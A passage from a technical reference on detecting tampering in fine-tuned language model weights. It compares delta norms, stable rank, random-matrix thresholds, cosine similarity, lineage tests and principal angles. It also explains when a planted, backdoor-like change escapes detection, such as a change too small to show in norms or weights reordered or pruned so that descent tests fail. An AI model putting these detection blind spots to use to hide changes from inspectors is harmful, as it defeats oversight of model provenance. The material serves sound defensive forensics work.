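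The size of a delta is a poor guide to its effect. Across Wang's eight pairs, larger deltas went with larger gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test (correlation 0.82), but Wang warns against reading much into eight models. The two 120B models are a counterexample, since their deltas were about equally large but their benchmark gains differed. One of them stores part of its weights in four bits, and training could not change those weights. In the other model, the corresponding weights held 43% of the squared change. (Squared Frobenius norms add up, so an inspector can split the total among parts of a model.) The stored change in the four-bit model matched the computed training update only weakly (cosine 0.12), so most of that small delta is rounding.

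### What random noise gives

To judge whether a delta is concentrated, an inspector needs to know the norms of a change with no structure. If the entries of an m × n matrix G are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, each squared entry averages s², so the Frobenius norm is close to s√(mn).

The spectral norm is the largest value of uᵀGv over all pairs of unit vectors u and v. For any one pair, uᵀGv is a Gaussian number with standard deviation s, so the norm is large only because there are so many pairs. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) bounds the maximum by comparing uᵀGv with a simpler quantity, s(g·u + h·v), where g and h are random Gaussian vectors with m and n entries. This quantity is largest when u points along g and v along h, where it equals s times the sum of the lengths of g and h, or about s(√m + √n). By Gordon's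 theorem, the average spectral norm of G is at most this value, and by the Bai–Yin law, the norm approaches it for large matrices.

Dividing the squared norms gives the stable rank of noise:

mn / (√m + √n)².

For a square matrix, the formula gives a stable rank of a quarter of its size. Altaf checked the formula on the difference between two random initializations of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and it matched the measured stable rank to within 0.01 of the maximum rank for every matrix shape.

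In the worked example, with s = 0.01 and m = n = 1,000, the noise has a Frobenius norm of 10, a spectral norm of 0.63 and a stable rank of 250. Its spectral norm varies very little from draw to draw, and the chance that it exceeds 0.69 is less than one in 100,000.

### When a planted direction stands out

Suppose the delta is this noise plus a planted rank-one matrix θuvᵀ. One might expect the largest singular value to rise gradually as θ grows. Instead it doesn't move until θ crosses a threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, established this behaviour for covariance matrices. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, extended it to rectangular matrices of the kind needed here. Rescaled to noise of deviation s, their threshold for large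 matrices is

θ = s(mn)^(1/4).

Above it, the largest singular value σ of the sum satisfies

σ² = θ² + s²(m + n) + s⁴mn/θ².

The right-hand side is smallest when θ is exactly at the threshold, and there it equals s²(√m + √n)², the square of the noise's own spectral norm. So the planted direction emerges from the noise continuously, starting from the top. Below the threshold, the top singular vectors are also almost perpendicular to the planted u and v, so the direction is lost along with the size. For the worked example, the threshold is 0.316:

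| Planted strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared cosine between top and planted direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.316 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.98 |

A planted direction is easier to find in a larger matrix. The threshold is (mn)^(−1/4) times the noise's Frobenius norm, which is 3.2% of that norm for the 1,000 × 1,000 example and 1.6% for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

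In the worked example, each of the three planted changes has a Frobenius norm of 1:

| Delta | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 10.00 | 0.63 | 250 |
| Noise + one row | 10.05 | 1.10 | 83 |
| Noise + dense rank-one matrix | 10.05 | 1.10 | 83 |
| Noise + ten entries | 10.05 | about 0.63 | about 250 |

The Frobenius norm rises to √(100 + 1) = 10.05 in all three cases because it depends only on the size of the planted change, not its shape. The spectral norm responds equally to the row and the dense rank-one matrix. Both have one nonzero singular value, equal to 1, and Gaussian noise has no preferred directions, so it doesn't matter whether u is concentrated on a single row or spread over all of them.

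The ten entries are in different rows and columns, so they form ten separate singular directions, each of strength 0.316. This is right at the threshold, so the spectral norm barely changes. Each entry is still 31.6 times the noise, so measures based on individual entries easily detect the change.

### Why half a percent is invisible

The planted change raises the Frobenius norm from 10 to 10.05. The norm of a million Gaussian numbers with standard deviation s = 0.01 fluctuates by only about 0.007, so an inspector who knew s exactly would notice this shift of seven standard deviations. But s depends on how hard the publisher trained the model, and the inspector doesn't know it to within half a percent.

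Khilar divided the delta norms of clean fine-tunes by their median within each matrix group. The ratios ranged from 0.960 to 1.047 for SmolLM2-360M, from 0.852 to 1.199 for GPT-2-medium and from 0.595 to 1.274 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Even the narrowest range is many times wider than half a percent. In Altaf's runs, changing only the random seed and data sample moved the norm by up to about 1%.

Changing the training recipe affects the norm far more. When Altaf trained on Python code for 1,820 steps instead of 680, the norm rose from 6.3 to 10.1, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. At that rate, adding 18 steps to 1,820 would raise the norm by half a percent. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning in a language model, found that one training recipe's delta was 2.0 to 2.4 times the size of another's in the layers it lists.

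Because the squared norms add, a planted change has to be large to show in the total. Its norm must be 32% of the ordinary delta's to raise the Frobenius norm by 5%, and 66% to raise it by 20%.

The spectral norm alone has the same weakness. If the publisher's training had made the noise twice as large, the noise alone would have a spectral norm of 1.26, more than the 1.10 of the example with its planted direction. But the Frobenius norm would double too, so stable rank, which depends only on the ratio of the two norms, would stay the same. The drop in stable rank from 250 to 83 would therefore be a clear signal if ordinary fine-tuning resembled Gaussian noise.

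### Five measures of rank

Altaf tested how closely it does, using five measures of how many directions an update occupies. Each starts from the singular values. Write pᵢ for the share of the total squared norm (the "energy") in direction i, that is σᵢ² divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. Write qᵢ for the same share computed from the σᵢ without squaring. The last two columns are averages over the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, as a percentage of the maximum rank:

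| Measure | Definition | Two-by-two delta | Instruction fine-tune | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01σ₁ | 2 | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ) | 1.75 | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| Energy rank | fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 1 | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 1.22 | 38.1% | 75.4% |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 1.11 | 9.7% | 43.6% |

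The fine-tune's threshold count is almost the same as that of noise, and Altaf at first concluded that the update was diffuse. But the update's stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both results are correct, because the update has a few strong directions followed by a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, against 0.6% in noise. Counting measures give every direction in the tail the same weight as the top one, while stable rank depends only on the top direction's share of the energy.

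A single outlier doesn't cause the gap, which remains when the top direction is removed. The stable rank is then 12.6% of its maximum for the update and 44.0% for noise. The threshold count depends heavily on an arbitrary cutoff. The update's count is 2% below that of noise at a cutoff of 0.01σ₁ and 18% below at 0.1σ₁.

To find out what causes the concentration, Altaf trained two base models on four kinds of text, with the same optimizer settings and nearly the same number of tokens. The texts were 10,000 instruction examples, Wikipedia articles, Python files, and the same Wikipedia articles with their words in random order.

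| Training text | Qwen2.5-0.5B: stable rank | Top direction's energy | SmolLM2-360M: stable rank | Top direction's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 4.2% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| Noise | 43.6% | 0.6% | 35.4% | 0.5% |
| Base weights W | 17.8% | 2.2% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

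A model can learn little beyond word frequencies from the scrambled text, but training on it gives the most concentrated update in both models. The cause is still unknown. Altaf tested one explanation, that the update mainly pushes the output towards frequent words, but the instruction and code updates also do this in the late layers.

The other three texts give similar results in Qwen2.5-0.5B. In SmolLM2-360M they differ by more than a change of seed would explain, but instruction data falls between code and Wikipedia. The same pattern is clearer in preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Altaf ran it once on real preferences and once with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. On new pairs, the first model chose the preferred answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, about chance. The two updates had the same Frobenius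 norm, 1.37, and stable ranks of 5.3% and 5.5%.

A low stable rank is therefore not suspicious by itself, and the separation threshold for Gaussian noise is a best case. If the ordinary delta in the worked example had a stable rank 4.5 times lower than that of noise, as the Qwen2.5-0.5B instruction fine-tune does, its largest singular value would be about 1.3 at the same Frobenius norm of 10. If its stable rank were 14 times lower, as SmolLM2-360M's is, the largest singular value would be about 2.4. In both cases, a planted direction of strength 1 would rank behind larger singular values produced by ordinary training.

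The baseline also has to match the type of matrix. In the Qwen instruction fine-tune, the stable rank was 3.2% of the maximum for query matrices and 25.1% for value matrices. A value matrix at 3.2% would be unusual, but an average over the whole model could hide it.

### Thirteen released pairs

Small training runs might not represent commercial models, so Altaf took the same measurements on published checkpoints. Seven pairs are a base and its instruct version, three are successive training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three are a base and a version specialized in code or mathematics. The last column gives the average number of singular values per matrix that exceed the largest one in Gaussian noise of the same size.

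| Update | Relative Frobenius norm | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Directions above noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M instruct | 8.1% | 8.6% | 35.4% | 30 |
| SmolLM2-360M instruct | 7.6% | 3.9% | 35.6% | 46 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | 6.2% | 7.5% | 33.6% | 140 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 7.8% | 28.0% | 43.4% | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 1.2% | 5.1% | 43.2% | 100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct | 12.7% | 12.4% | 34.2% | 72 |
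| Qwen3-8B instruct | 8.4% | 8.2% | 37.3% | 243 |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | 9.8% | 8.0% | 33.6% | 137 |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference training | 0.4% | 1.2% | 33.6% | 114 |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 1.3% | 33.6% | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 19.4% | 43.4% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 19.1% | 43.2% | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 20.0% | 43.2% | 61 |

Every update is 1.6 to 27 times as concentrated as noise, but by the threshold count they all have between 91% and 99% of full rank. Flagging every direction above the noise would mark 22 to 243 directions in each matrix of these ordinary releases. Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from the two most concentrated updates, the last two OLMo 2 stages, because they are mostly below the rounding floor.

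Stable rank also fails to detect a wrong base. When Altaf subtracted the main published version of the OLMo 2 1B base from the fine-tuned model, the difference had a stable rank of 7.7%, close to the 8.0% of the true update. The published base and the fine-tuned model don't share a random initialization.

### Norms of the weights themselves

Some studies compute norms or ranks of W and W′ separately and compare the results, which avoids the subtraction. Weyl's inequality limits what they can find. For every i,

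|σᵢ(W + ΔW) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂.

No singular value of the weights can change by more than the spectral norm of the delta. In the worked example, the base's largest singular value is about 63, and the delta with its planted direction can change it by at most 1.10, or 1.7%. The actual change is far smaller. The Frobenius norm of the weights increases from 1,000 to about 1,000.05 after fine-tuning, and the planted change accounts for 0.0005 of that 0.05 increase.

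If the base matrix is not subtracted, it acts as noise with s = 1 instead of 0.01. This raises the separation threshold for a planted direction a hundredfold, from 0.316 to 31.6, so a planted change of strength 1 no longer separates from the noise.

*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang et al., 2025) reports that when LLaMA3-8B was fine-tuned on commonsense questions, the singular values of W before and after largely overlapped, except that the few largest had grown. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) uses the Frobenius norm of W in each layer as a fingerprint to compare more than 110 pairs of models. The fingerprint separated unrelated models from models in the same series, but it gave models with a shared base uniformly high similarity, so telling those apart required comparing singular directions.

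A nearly unchanged effective rank of W doesn't show that an update was minor, either. *Timber* (2025), a paper on refining instruct models, found that post-training hardly alters the entropy effective rank of the weights and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf reproduced the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, where post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13%. Altaf then added Gaussian noise to the base model, matrix by matrix, with the same Frobenius norm as the real update. The noise changed the effective rank by only 0.5%, but accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. The instruct model produced by the real update scored 64.5%.

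## Cosine similarity of flattened weights and deltas

Unlike the norms in the previous section, which measure how far a matrix moved, cosine similarity compares direction and ignores size. Papers use the same name for two different comparisons. Comparing the base's weights with the derivative's helps to settle whether the derivative descends from that base. Comparing the deltas of two derivatives of one base shows whether the two fine-tunes changed the model in a similar way. A cosine of 0.01 between two sets of weights suggests that the models are unrelated, but the same value between two deltas can be many times what chance would produce.

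### The formula

Flattening a matrix means writing its rows one after another as a single long vector. For two matrices X and Y of the same shape,

cos(X, Y) = ⟨X, Y⟩ / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F),

where ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The two-by-two base and derivative from the first section have a cosine of 0.9998.

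Computing the cosine similarity takes one pass over both files, but the sums need 64-bit arithmetic. The bf16 format has no number between 0.9961 and 1, so a program that used it for the calculation would output exactly 1 for nearly every fine-tune.

### Base weights against derivative weights

Suppose the delta is orthogonal to the base matrix, so that ⟨W, ΔW⟩ = 0. Then ⟨W, W′⟩ = ‖W‖_F², and by Pythagoras ‖W′‖_F² = ‖W‖_F² + ‖ΔW‖_F². If ε is the relative Frobenius norm of the delta, it follows that

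cos(W, W′) = 1/√(1 + ε²).

A 1% change in the weights gives a cosine similarity of 0.99995, and a 5% change gives 0.9988. Even a cosine of 0.99 allows a change of about 14%.

When the delta is not orthogonal, the cosine also depends on the ratio r = ‖W′‖_F / ‖W‖_F:

cos(W, W′) = (1 + r² − ε²) / 2r.

The weight cosine therefore depends only on the Frobenius norms of W, W′ and ΔW. If training leaves the weight norm unchanged, r is 1 and the cosine is 1 − ε²/2, which for small ε is nearly the same as before.

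The orthogonal formula works well for ordinary fine-tunes. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, measured weight cosines for instruct and medical versions of three models, and Altaf did so for the thirteen released pairs described earlier. Their figures can be set beside the cosines that the published delta sizes predict:

| Pair | Relative Frobenius norm | Cosine predicted | Cosine measured |
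|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.5% | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| OLMo 2 1B, true base to supervised fine-tune | 9.8% | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Seven base/instruct pairs | 1.2–12.7% | 0.992–0.9999 | 0.99 or more |
| Three code and mathematics specialists | 89–156% | 0.54–0.75 | 0.20–0.60 |

The specialists, which trained on far more data, fall below the prediction, so their deltas are not orthogonal to W. Long training tends to keep the norm of the weights roughly steady, partly because weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. If the norm stays steady, a large delta must point partly against W. The constant-norm formula gives cosines of 0.60 and 0.58 for the two code models, in line with the top of the measured range. The 0.20 presumably belongs to the mathematics model, since the code models' deltas are at most 92% of the base's norm and cannot push the cosine below 0.39. If so,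 the norm of the mathematics model's weights has grown to about 1.4 times the base's.

The weight cosine is almost useless for finding local tampering. In the worked example, fine-tuning noise alone gives a cosine of 0.9999500. Adding the planted change, whose norm is a tenth of the noise's, lowers it to 0.9999495, whether the change is in one row, in ten entries or spread across the whole matrix. A slightly longer training run would have the same effect.

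A high cosine is also weak evidence that the model's behaviour changed little. Tanwar and colleagues found cosines of 0.9975 to 0.9999 and took them as a sign that fine-tuning alters only a small part of the model's representation space. But random noise of the same size, spread over all the weights, would give the same cosine. The noise that wrecked Qwen3-0.6B's arithmetic in Altaf's experiment, described in the previous section, leaves a cosine of about 0.992 with the base.

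### Weight similarity as evidence of descent

Every metric in this reference requires the correct base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that naming a base model on a model's page is optional and that no mechanism checks whether the named base is correct. It adds that Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoor detection, which starts from the difference between two models, works less well without the base's weights.

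The main revision of a released base model can be the wrong one to compare against, even when the publisher is honest. The supervised fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B, for example, does not descend from the main revision of its base. Altaf measured a cosine of 0.00 between the two over all 112 attention and MLP matrices. The repository's side branches hold checkpoints from three mid-training runs. The last checkpoint of the third run has a cosine of 0.995 with the fine-tuned model, while the first two runs, which the model card calls exploratory, reach 0.991, so Altaf used the third as the base. The model card does not explain the mismatch, and Altaf had not confirmed its cause with the maintainers.

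Cosine similarity separates a wrong base from very long training, with the specialists scoring at least 0.20. Stable rank did not detect the mismatch, as the previous section noted, because the difference between two trained matrices inherits the structure of both. The relative Frobenius norm is also unreliable, because the mathematics specialist is further from its real base than two unrelated matrices of equal norm are from each other.

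How low may the cosine go before descent becomes doubtful? Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared 14 source models from seven families with 49 candidates. Related pairs averaged 0.906 and unrelated pairs 0.034. With a cutoff of 0.5, the cosine identified 91.7% of the 84 related pairs and raised no false alarm among 588 unrelated ones. They also compared Llama-2 7B with six models trained further from it. The last column below gives the size of the change that each cosine implies, from the constant-norm formula to the orthogonal one:

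| Derivative of Llama-2 7B | Further training, tokens | Cosine | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.9980 | 6% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.9986 | 5% |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9996 | 3% |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.9276 | 38–40% |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.5333 | 97–159% |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.5081 | 99–170% |

For short training runs, the number of training tokens is a poor predictor of how much the weights change. The finance model changed about twice as much as WizardMath, though it was trained on less than a hundredth of the data. For the longest runs, the cosine similarity approaches the cutoff but is still far above the values for unrelated models.

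But the score for unrelated models is not always close to zero. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports 0.089 between Llama-2 7B and OpenLLaMA, an independent model with the same architecture, and 0.158 between Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. This may happen because matching groups of weights share a nonzero average, as normalization weights do because they are generally positive. Two independent sets of numbers whose mean is 0.3 standard deviations have an expected cosine of 0.08. Restricting the comparison to attention and MLP matrices, as Altaf did, should remove some of this effect. The gap between 0.158 for unrelated models and 0.20 for a real derivative is small, so an inspector should calibrate the score on models known to be unrelated, using the same set of matrices.

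A derivative can also score low if its weights no longer line up with the base's. When Tang and colleagues reordered units in Qwen2.5-7B without changing what the model computes, the cosine with the original fell to 0.59 for the MLP units alone, 0.56 for attention, and 0.09 when they combined these with a reordering of the hidden dimension. For Llama-3.1-8B, the combined figure was 0.04. Structured pruning, which removes whole rows and columns, lowered the cosine of two Llama-2 models to between 0.02 and 0.03, the same as for unrelated models. A cosine near zero is good evidence against descent only after ruling out reordering.

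Some alternatives need no alignment but have other drawbacks. Tang and colleagues also tested a score built from products of weights that reordering cannot change. It stayed at 1.0000 under every reordering but dropped to about 0.02 for CodeLlama and Llemma, where the plain cosine still gave 0.5. Their own method worked both under reordering and on these two models, but it requires running the models on sample text. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares how the distribution of attention weights varies from layer to layer, which doesn't require matching entries. It applied this method to the dispute over whether Huawei's Pangu model derives from Qwen2.5-14B, and reported that their correlation was a clear outlier. Most other pairs of models correlated between 0.3 and 0.7, a much higher background than for the weight cosine, so an outlier is weaker evidence.

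### The cosine between two deltas

The second measure takes two derivatives A and B of one base and compares what training did to each:

cos(ΔA, ΔB) = ⟨ΔA, ΔB⟩ / (‖ΔA‖_F ‖ΔB‖_F).

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which calls a delta a "task vector", used this cosine to study why adding several deltas to one base can produce a model that handles several tasks. For two LoRA adapters, the inspector can compute the inner product without forming the full delta matrices, because ⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ equals the trace of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ), and the dimensions of both factors are the adapters' ranks.

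If two deltas with N entries are independent and have no structure, their cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√N. When both are scaled to length 1, the cosine is the component of one along the direction of the other. The squares of a scaled delta's N components sum to 1, so its component along any fixed direction has an average square of 1/N. The baseline is 0 ± 0.001 for the million entries of the worked example and about 0 ± 0.00001 for a whole model with seven billion weights.

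Suppose two people fine-tune the example matrix separately, each adding independent noise of norm 10 and the same planted change of norm 1. The planted parts contribute 1 × 1 to the inner product, and each delta has a squared norm of 100 + 1, so the expected cosine is 1/101 = 0.0099. That is ten standard deviations above chance, though the planted change raises each delta's Frobenius norm by only half a percent. As with the norm, the form of the planted change makes no difference.

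The catch is that both deltas must contain it. A tampered delta and a clean one have an expected cosine of zero, exactly like two clean ones. The test is useful when an inspector suspects that several published models have a common source of tampering, or already possesses the planted matrix, for example from an earlier incident. Comparing the suspect's delta directly with that matrix gives 1/√101, or about 0.1, which is a hundred times the chance level. (The same cosine can also compare single rows, where a local change has less noise to compete with.)

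### Why clean fine-tunes can agree

Real deltas do not behave like independent noise. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports delta cosines for 16 families of models, each made up of a base and its published derivatives. The median within a family ranged from 0.00001 to 0.011, and was 0.0087 for GPT-2. Independent noise would give about 0.0013 for the smallest of GPT-2's matrices and less for the others. So in some small models, ordinary siblings have delta cosines as high as the two tampered matrices in the worked example.

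This can happen because the two runs start from the same weights, so the directions in which the loss falls fastest at the start are similar. Altaf found that clean fine-tunes on different data share more of their strongest directions than expected by chance. The training method also matters. *Parameter Efficient Multi-task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization* (2023) fine-tuned Flan-T5 on different text tasks and found low similarity between the deltas after full fine-tuning and higher similarity after LoRA.

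Storage precision can also raise the cosine similarity between two deltas. If the base is in fp32 and both derivatives are in bf16, every weight that training barely moved contributes the same rounding error to both deltas. Rounding the base to bf16 before subtracting, as described earlier, removes this error.

Long training adds another shared component, which points against W. If the weight norm stays constant, a delta with 90% of the norm of W has a cosine of −0.45 with W. Two such deltas have a cosine of 0.2 with each other from this component alone. Tanwar and colleagues compared the chat, code, mathematics and medical versions of Qwen2.5-7B and found mostly low similarity between their deltas, with the medical delta orthogonal to the code and mathematics ones. The code and mathematics deltas were similar, which they link to the closeness of the two subjects. Some of that similarity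 may come from the component against W that both deltas share.

The highest cosines are evidence of shared ancestry that the model pages leave out. In Li and colleagues' list, three preference-trained versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, published by three different accounts, have delta cosines of at least 0.9999. If all three started from the instruct version, most of each delta would be the same base-to-instruct change, and the publishers' own training would barely affect the cosine. Two Qwen3-8B derivatives have a cosine of 0.9985, and their names suggest that one is a continuation of the other, which would explain the similarity.

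Subtracting the wrong base also makes deltas similar. If neither A nor B descends from W, both deltas contain −W. When the three matrices are independent and have equal norms, the expected cosine is 0.5, and it is higher if A and B have smaller weights than W. In Li and colleagues' GPT-2 family, the deltas of a Malayalam model and a model trained on children's stories have a cosine of 0.96 and are 27 to 406 times as large as the deltas of four other GPT-2 derivatives. Models trained from scratch in GPT-2's architecture would produce this pattern, though the paper does not investigate it. Computing the cosine between each model's weights and GPT-2's would show whether the models descend from GPT-2.

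### Which checkpoint came first

The cosine is symmetric, so it can show that two checkpoints are related but not which one is the parent. Li and colleagues address this by using a third checkpoint from the same family, which they call a witness.

Let a parent p have two children with updates uᵢ and uⱼ. Seen from the parent, the two children lie in the directions uᵢ and uⱼ, whose cosine ρ is normally near zero. Seen from child i, the parent lies in the direction −uᵢ and the other child in the direction uⱼ − uᵢ. Both directions undo uᵢ, so they agree. With λ = ‖uᵢ‖ / ‖uⱼ‖, the cosine seen from the child is

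(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

If the updates are the same size and orthogonal, the cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.707, measured from the child and 0 measured from the parent. Whenever ρ < λ/2, the child's value is higher, so an inspector can identify the parent by computing the cosine from each model and choosing the one with the lower value.

Li and colleagues tried this on 176 language-model checkpoints. The average cosine was 0.023 when measured from the parent and 0.553 when measured from the child. With one witness per decision, the test was right in 95.3% of cases, compared with 76.9% for picking the checkpoint with the smaller norm. Averaging over all available witnesses raised accuracy to 99.4%. The method also found the root of 15 of 16 families by looking for the checkpoint from which the directions to all the others were most independent.

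The 73 errors among 1,542 single-witness decisions all had ρ above λ/2. Some involved siblings with nearly the same delta, such as the Qwen trio. In others, the child had hardly changed. For example, one derivative of SmolLM2-360M has a delta 500 million times smaller than a sibling's.

A variant replaces the plain cosine with the overlap between the 16 strongest input directions of each delta, taken from the SVD. It is slightly less accurate with one witness (93.5%), but it identified all 16 roots. Li and colleagues describe it as more robust than the plain cosine, though their experiments support this only for pruning. They tested noise only with the plain cosine, on GPT-2 and TinyLlama, and its accuracy did not fall even when the noise was ten times the size of the update. Noise in the child helps the test, because both deltas measured from the child then contain it. When they rounded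 whole families to 8 bits, the plain cosine was more accurate with one witness (97.0% against 93.1%).

The difference appeared when they pruned every GPT-2 derivative, setting the smallest weights to zero, and left the base intact:

| Smallest weights set to zero | Plain cosine | SVD variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| 2% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| 10% | 53.3% | 77.8% |
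| 30% | 17.8% | 41.1% |
| 50% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

The test collapses because pruning removes nearly the same weights from every derivative, which adds a common component to every delta. In a Gaussian matrix, the smallest 10% of the entries hold about 2.3% of the norm. This common component dominates an ordinary update of 1% and raises ρ to about 0.8, well past the limit of one half for updates of equal size. At 30% sparsity, the test is wrong far more than half the time because every derivative looks like a parent.

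The method is also limited as evidence because the correct answers in these experiments come from publishers' declarations on Hugging Face, which a descent test is meant to check. It assumes that the weights line up entry by entry and that the witness belongs to the family. Li and colleagues did not test checkpoints altered to mislead it.

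## Principal angles between singular subspaces

Cosine similarity reduces the comparison of two whole matrices to one number, so a diffuse difference can hide a change in a few important directions. Principal angles compare only the strongest singular directions of two matrices and measure how far one set tilts from the other. An inspector can compare a base's weights with its derivative's to see how far training turned the base's dominant directions, or compare two deltas to see whether two fine-tunes acted along the same directions.

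### Definition and computation

The top k left singular vectors of a matrix span the k-dimensional subspace of output directions in which the matrix responds most strongly. The top k right singular vectors span the corresponding subspace of input directions.

Two k-dimensional subspaces have k principal angles between them, just as two lines have one. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the subspaces coincide, all k angles are 0°.

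Björck and Golub published the standard algorithm in 1973:

1. Compute the SVD of both matrices and keep the top k left vectors of each (or the top k right vectors) as the columns of U₁ and U₂.
2. Multiply them to get C = U₁ᵀU₂, a k × k table of cosines between individual vectors.
3. Compute the singular values of C. Each one is the cosine of a principal angle.

Step 3 makes the result independent of the vectors chosen to describe each subspace. For example, two perpendicular vectors describe the same plane as those vectors turned 45° within it. Comparing the two descriptions gives a C whose entries are all 0.707 or −0.707, but both singular values are 1, so both angles are 0°.

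The SVDs are quick to compute. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on training models without rotating their dominant directions, reports extracting the top singular vectors of Llama-3.1-8B's pretrained matrices in around three minutes. A LoRA adapter needs no SVD of a full matrix, since the columns of B span the delta's output subspace and the rows of A span its input subspace.

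Papers summarise the k angles differently. Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026) report the average squared cosine in *CERSA*, which describes a low-memory fine-tuning method. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses the average angle, and Zhu and colleagues plot the individual angles and the largest one. If 99 of 100 angles are 0° and one is 90°, the largest angle makes the new direction obvious, but the average squared cosine is still 99% and the average angle is only 0.9°.

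### Small angles need the sine

The cosine hardly changes near 0°. An angle of 0.01° has a cosine of 0.999999985, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, so the computed angle is zero. In bf16, the smallest nonzero angle that a cosine can represent is about 5°. Rounding can also push a computed cosine slightly above 1, where the angle is undefined, so programs cap it at 1.

The remedy is to compute sines for small angles. The matrix

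S = U₂ − U₁(U₁ᵀU₂)

contains what remains of U₂ after removing the part that lies in the first subspace, and its singular values are the sines of the principal angles. The sine of 0.01° is 0.000175, which 32-bit arithmetic represents easily. A careful program uses the sine below 45° and the cosine above it.

### Keeping too many vectors

The 1,000 left singular vectors of a full-rank 1,000 × 1,000 matrix together span the whole output space. If a comparison of two such matrices uses all of these vectors, every principal angle is zero, even if the models are unrelated.

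Unrelated singular subspaces start to overlap well before k reaches the full dimension n. The squared cosines of the principal angles between two unrelated k-dimensional subspaces average k/n. Once k exceeds n/2, the subspaces must intersect, and at least 2k − n of the angles are exactly zero. With n = 1,000 and k = 600, the subspaces of two unrelated matrices have at least 200 zero angles.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* keeps up to 512 left singular vectors per matrix and averages over seven types of matrix in each layer. The key and value matrices have 512 outputs in Qwen2.5-7B and 256 in Qwen2.5-3B, so the kept vectors span the whole output space and the angles are zero by construction. The layer average in these two models is therefore five sevenths of the average for the other five types. This lowers all the curves for a model by the same factor and does not change the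 ranking of training methods, but the Qwen figures are not comparable with those for Llama-3.1-8B, whose key and value matrices have 1,024 outputs.

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, keep all the left singular vectors of matrices with at least as many inputs as outputs. They report that the left vectors of the base and the derivative span the same space, and conclude that post-training only rotates the directions that pretraining formed. But the left vectors of any two matrices of that shape span the same space, as do the right vectors if the matrices are square. A shared space is informative only for the right vectors of matrices with more inputs than outputs.

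### How far a change can turn a singular vector

Wedin's theorem (1972) limits the rotation. In the form that Zhu and colleagues use, the sine of the largest principal angle between the top-k subspaces of W and W′ is at most

‖ΔW‖₂ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁).

The bound is the spectral norm of the delta divided by the gap between the last singular value kept and the first one left out. It applies to both the left and right subspaces.

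The same delta can rotate singular vectors by very different amounts depending on the gap. Let W have 10 and 9.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let training add 0.05 to both off-diagonal entries. With k = 1, the bound gives a sine of at most 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, or 30°. Each singular vector actually rotates by 22.5°. If the second singular value is 5 instead of 9.9, the same delta rotates them by only 0.57°. In both cases the angles for k = 2 are zero, because the two vectors still span the same plane.

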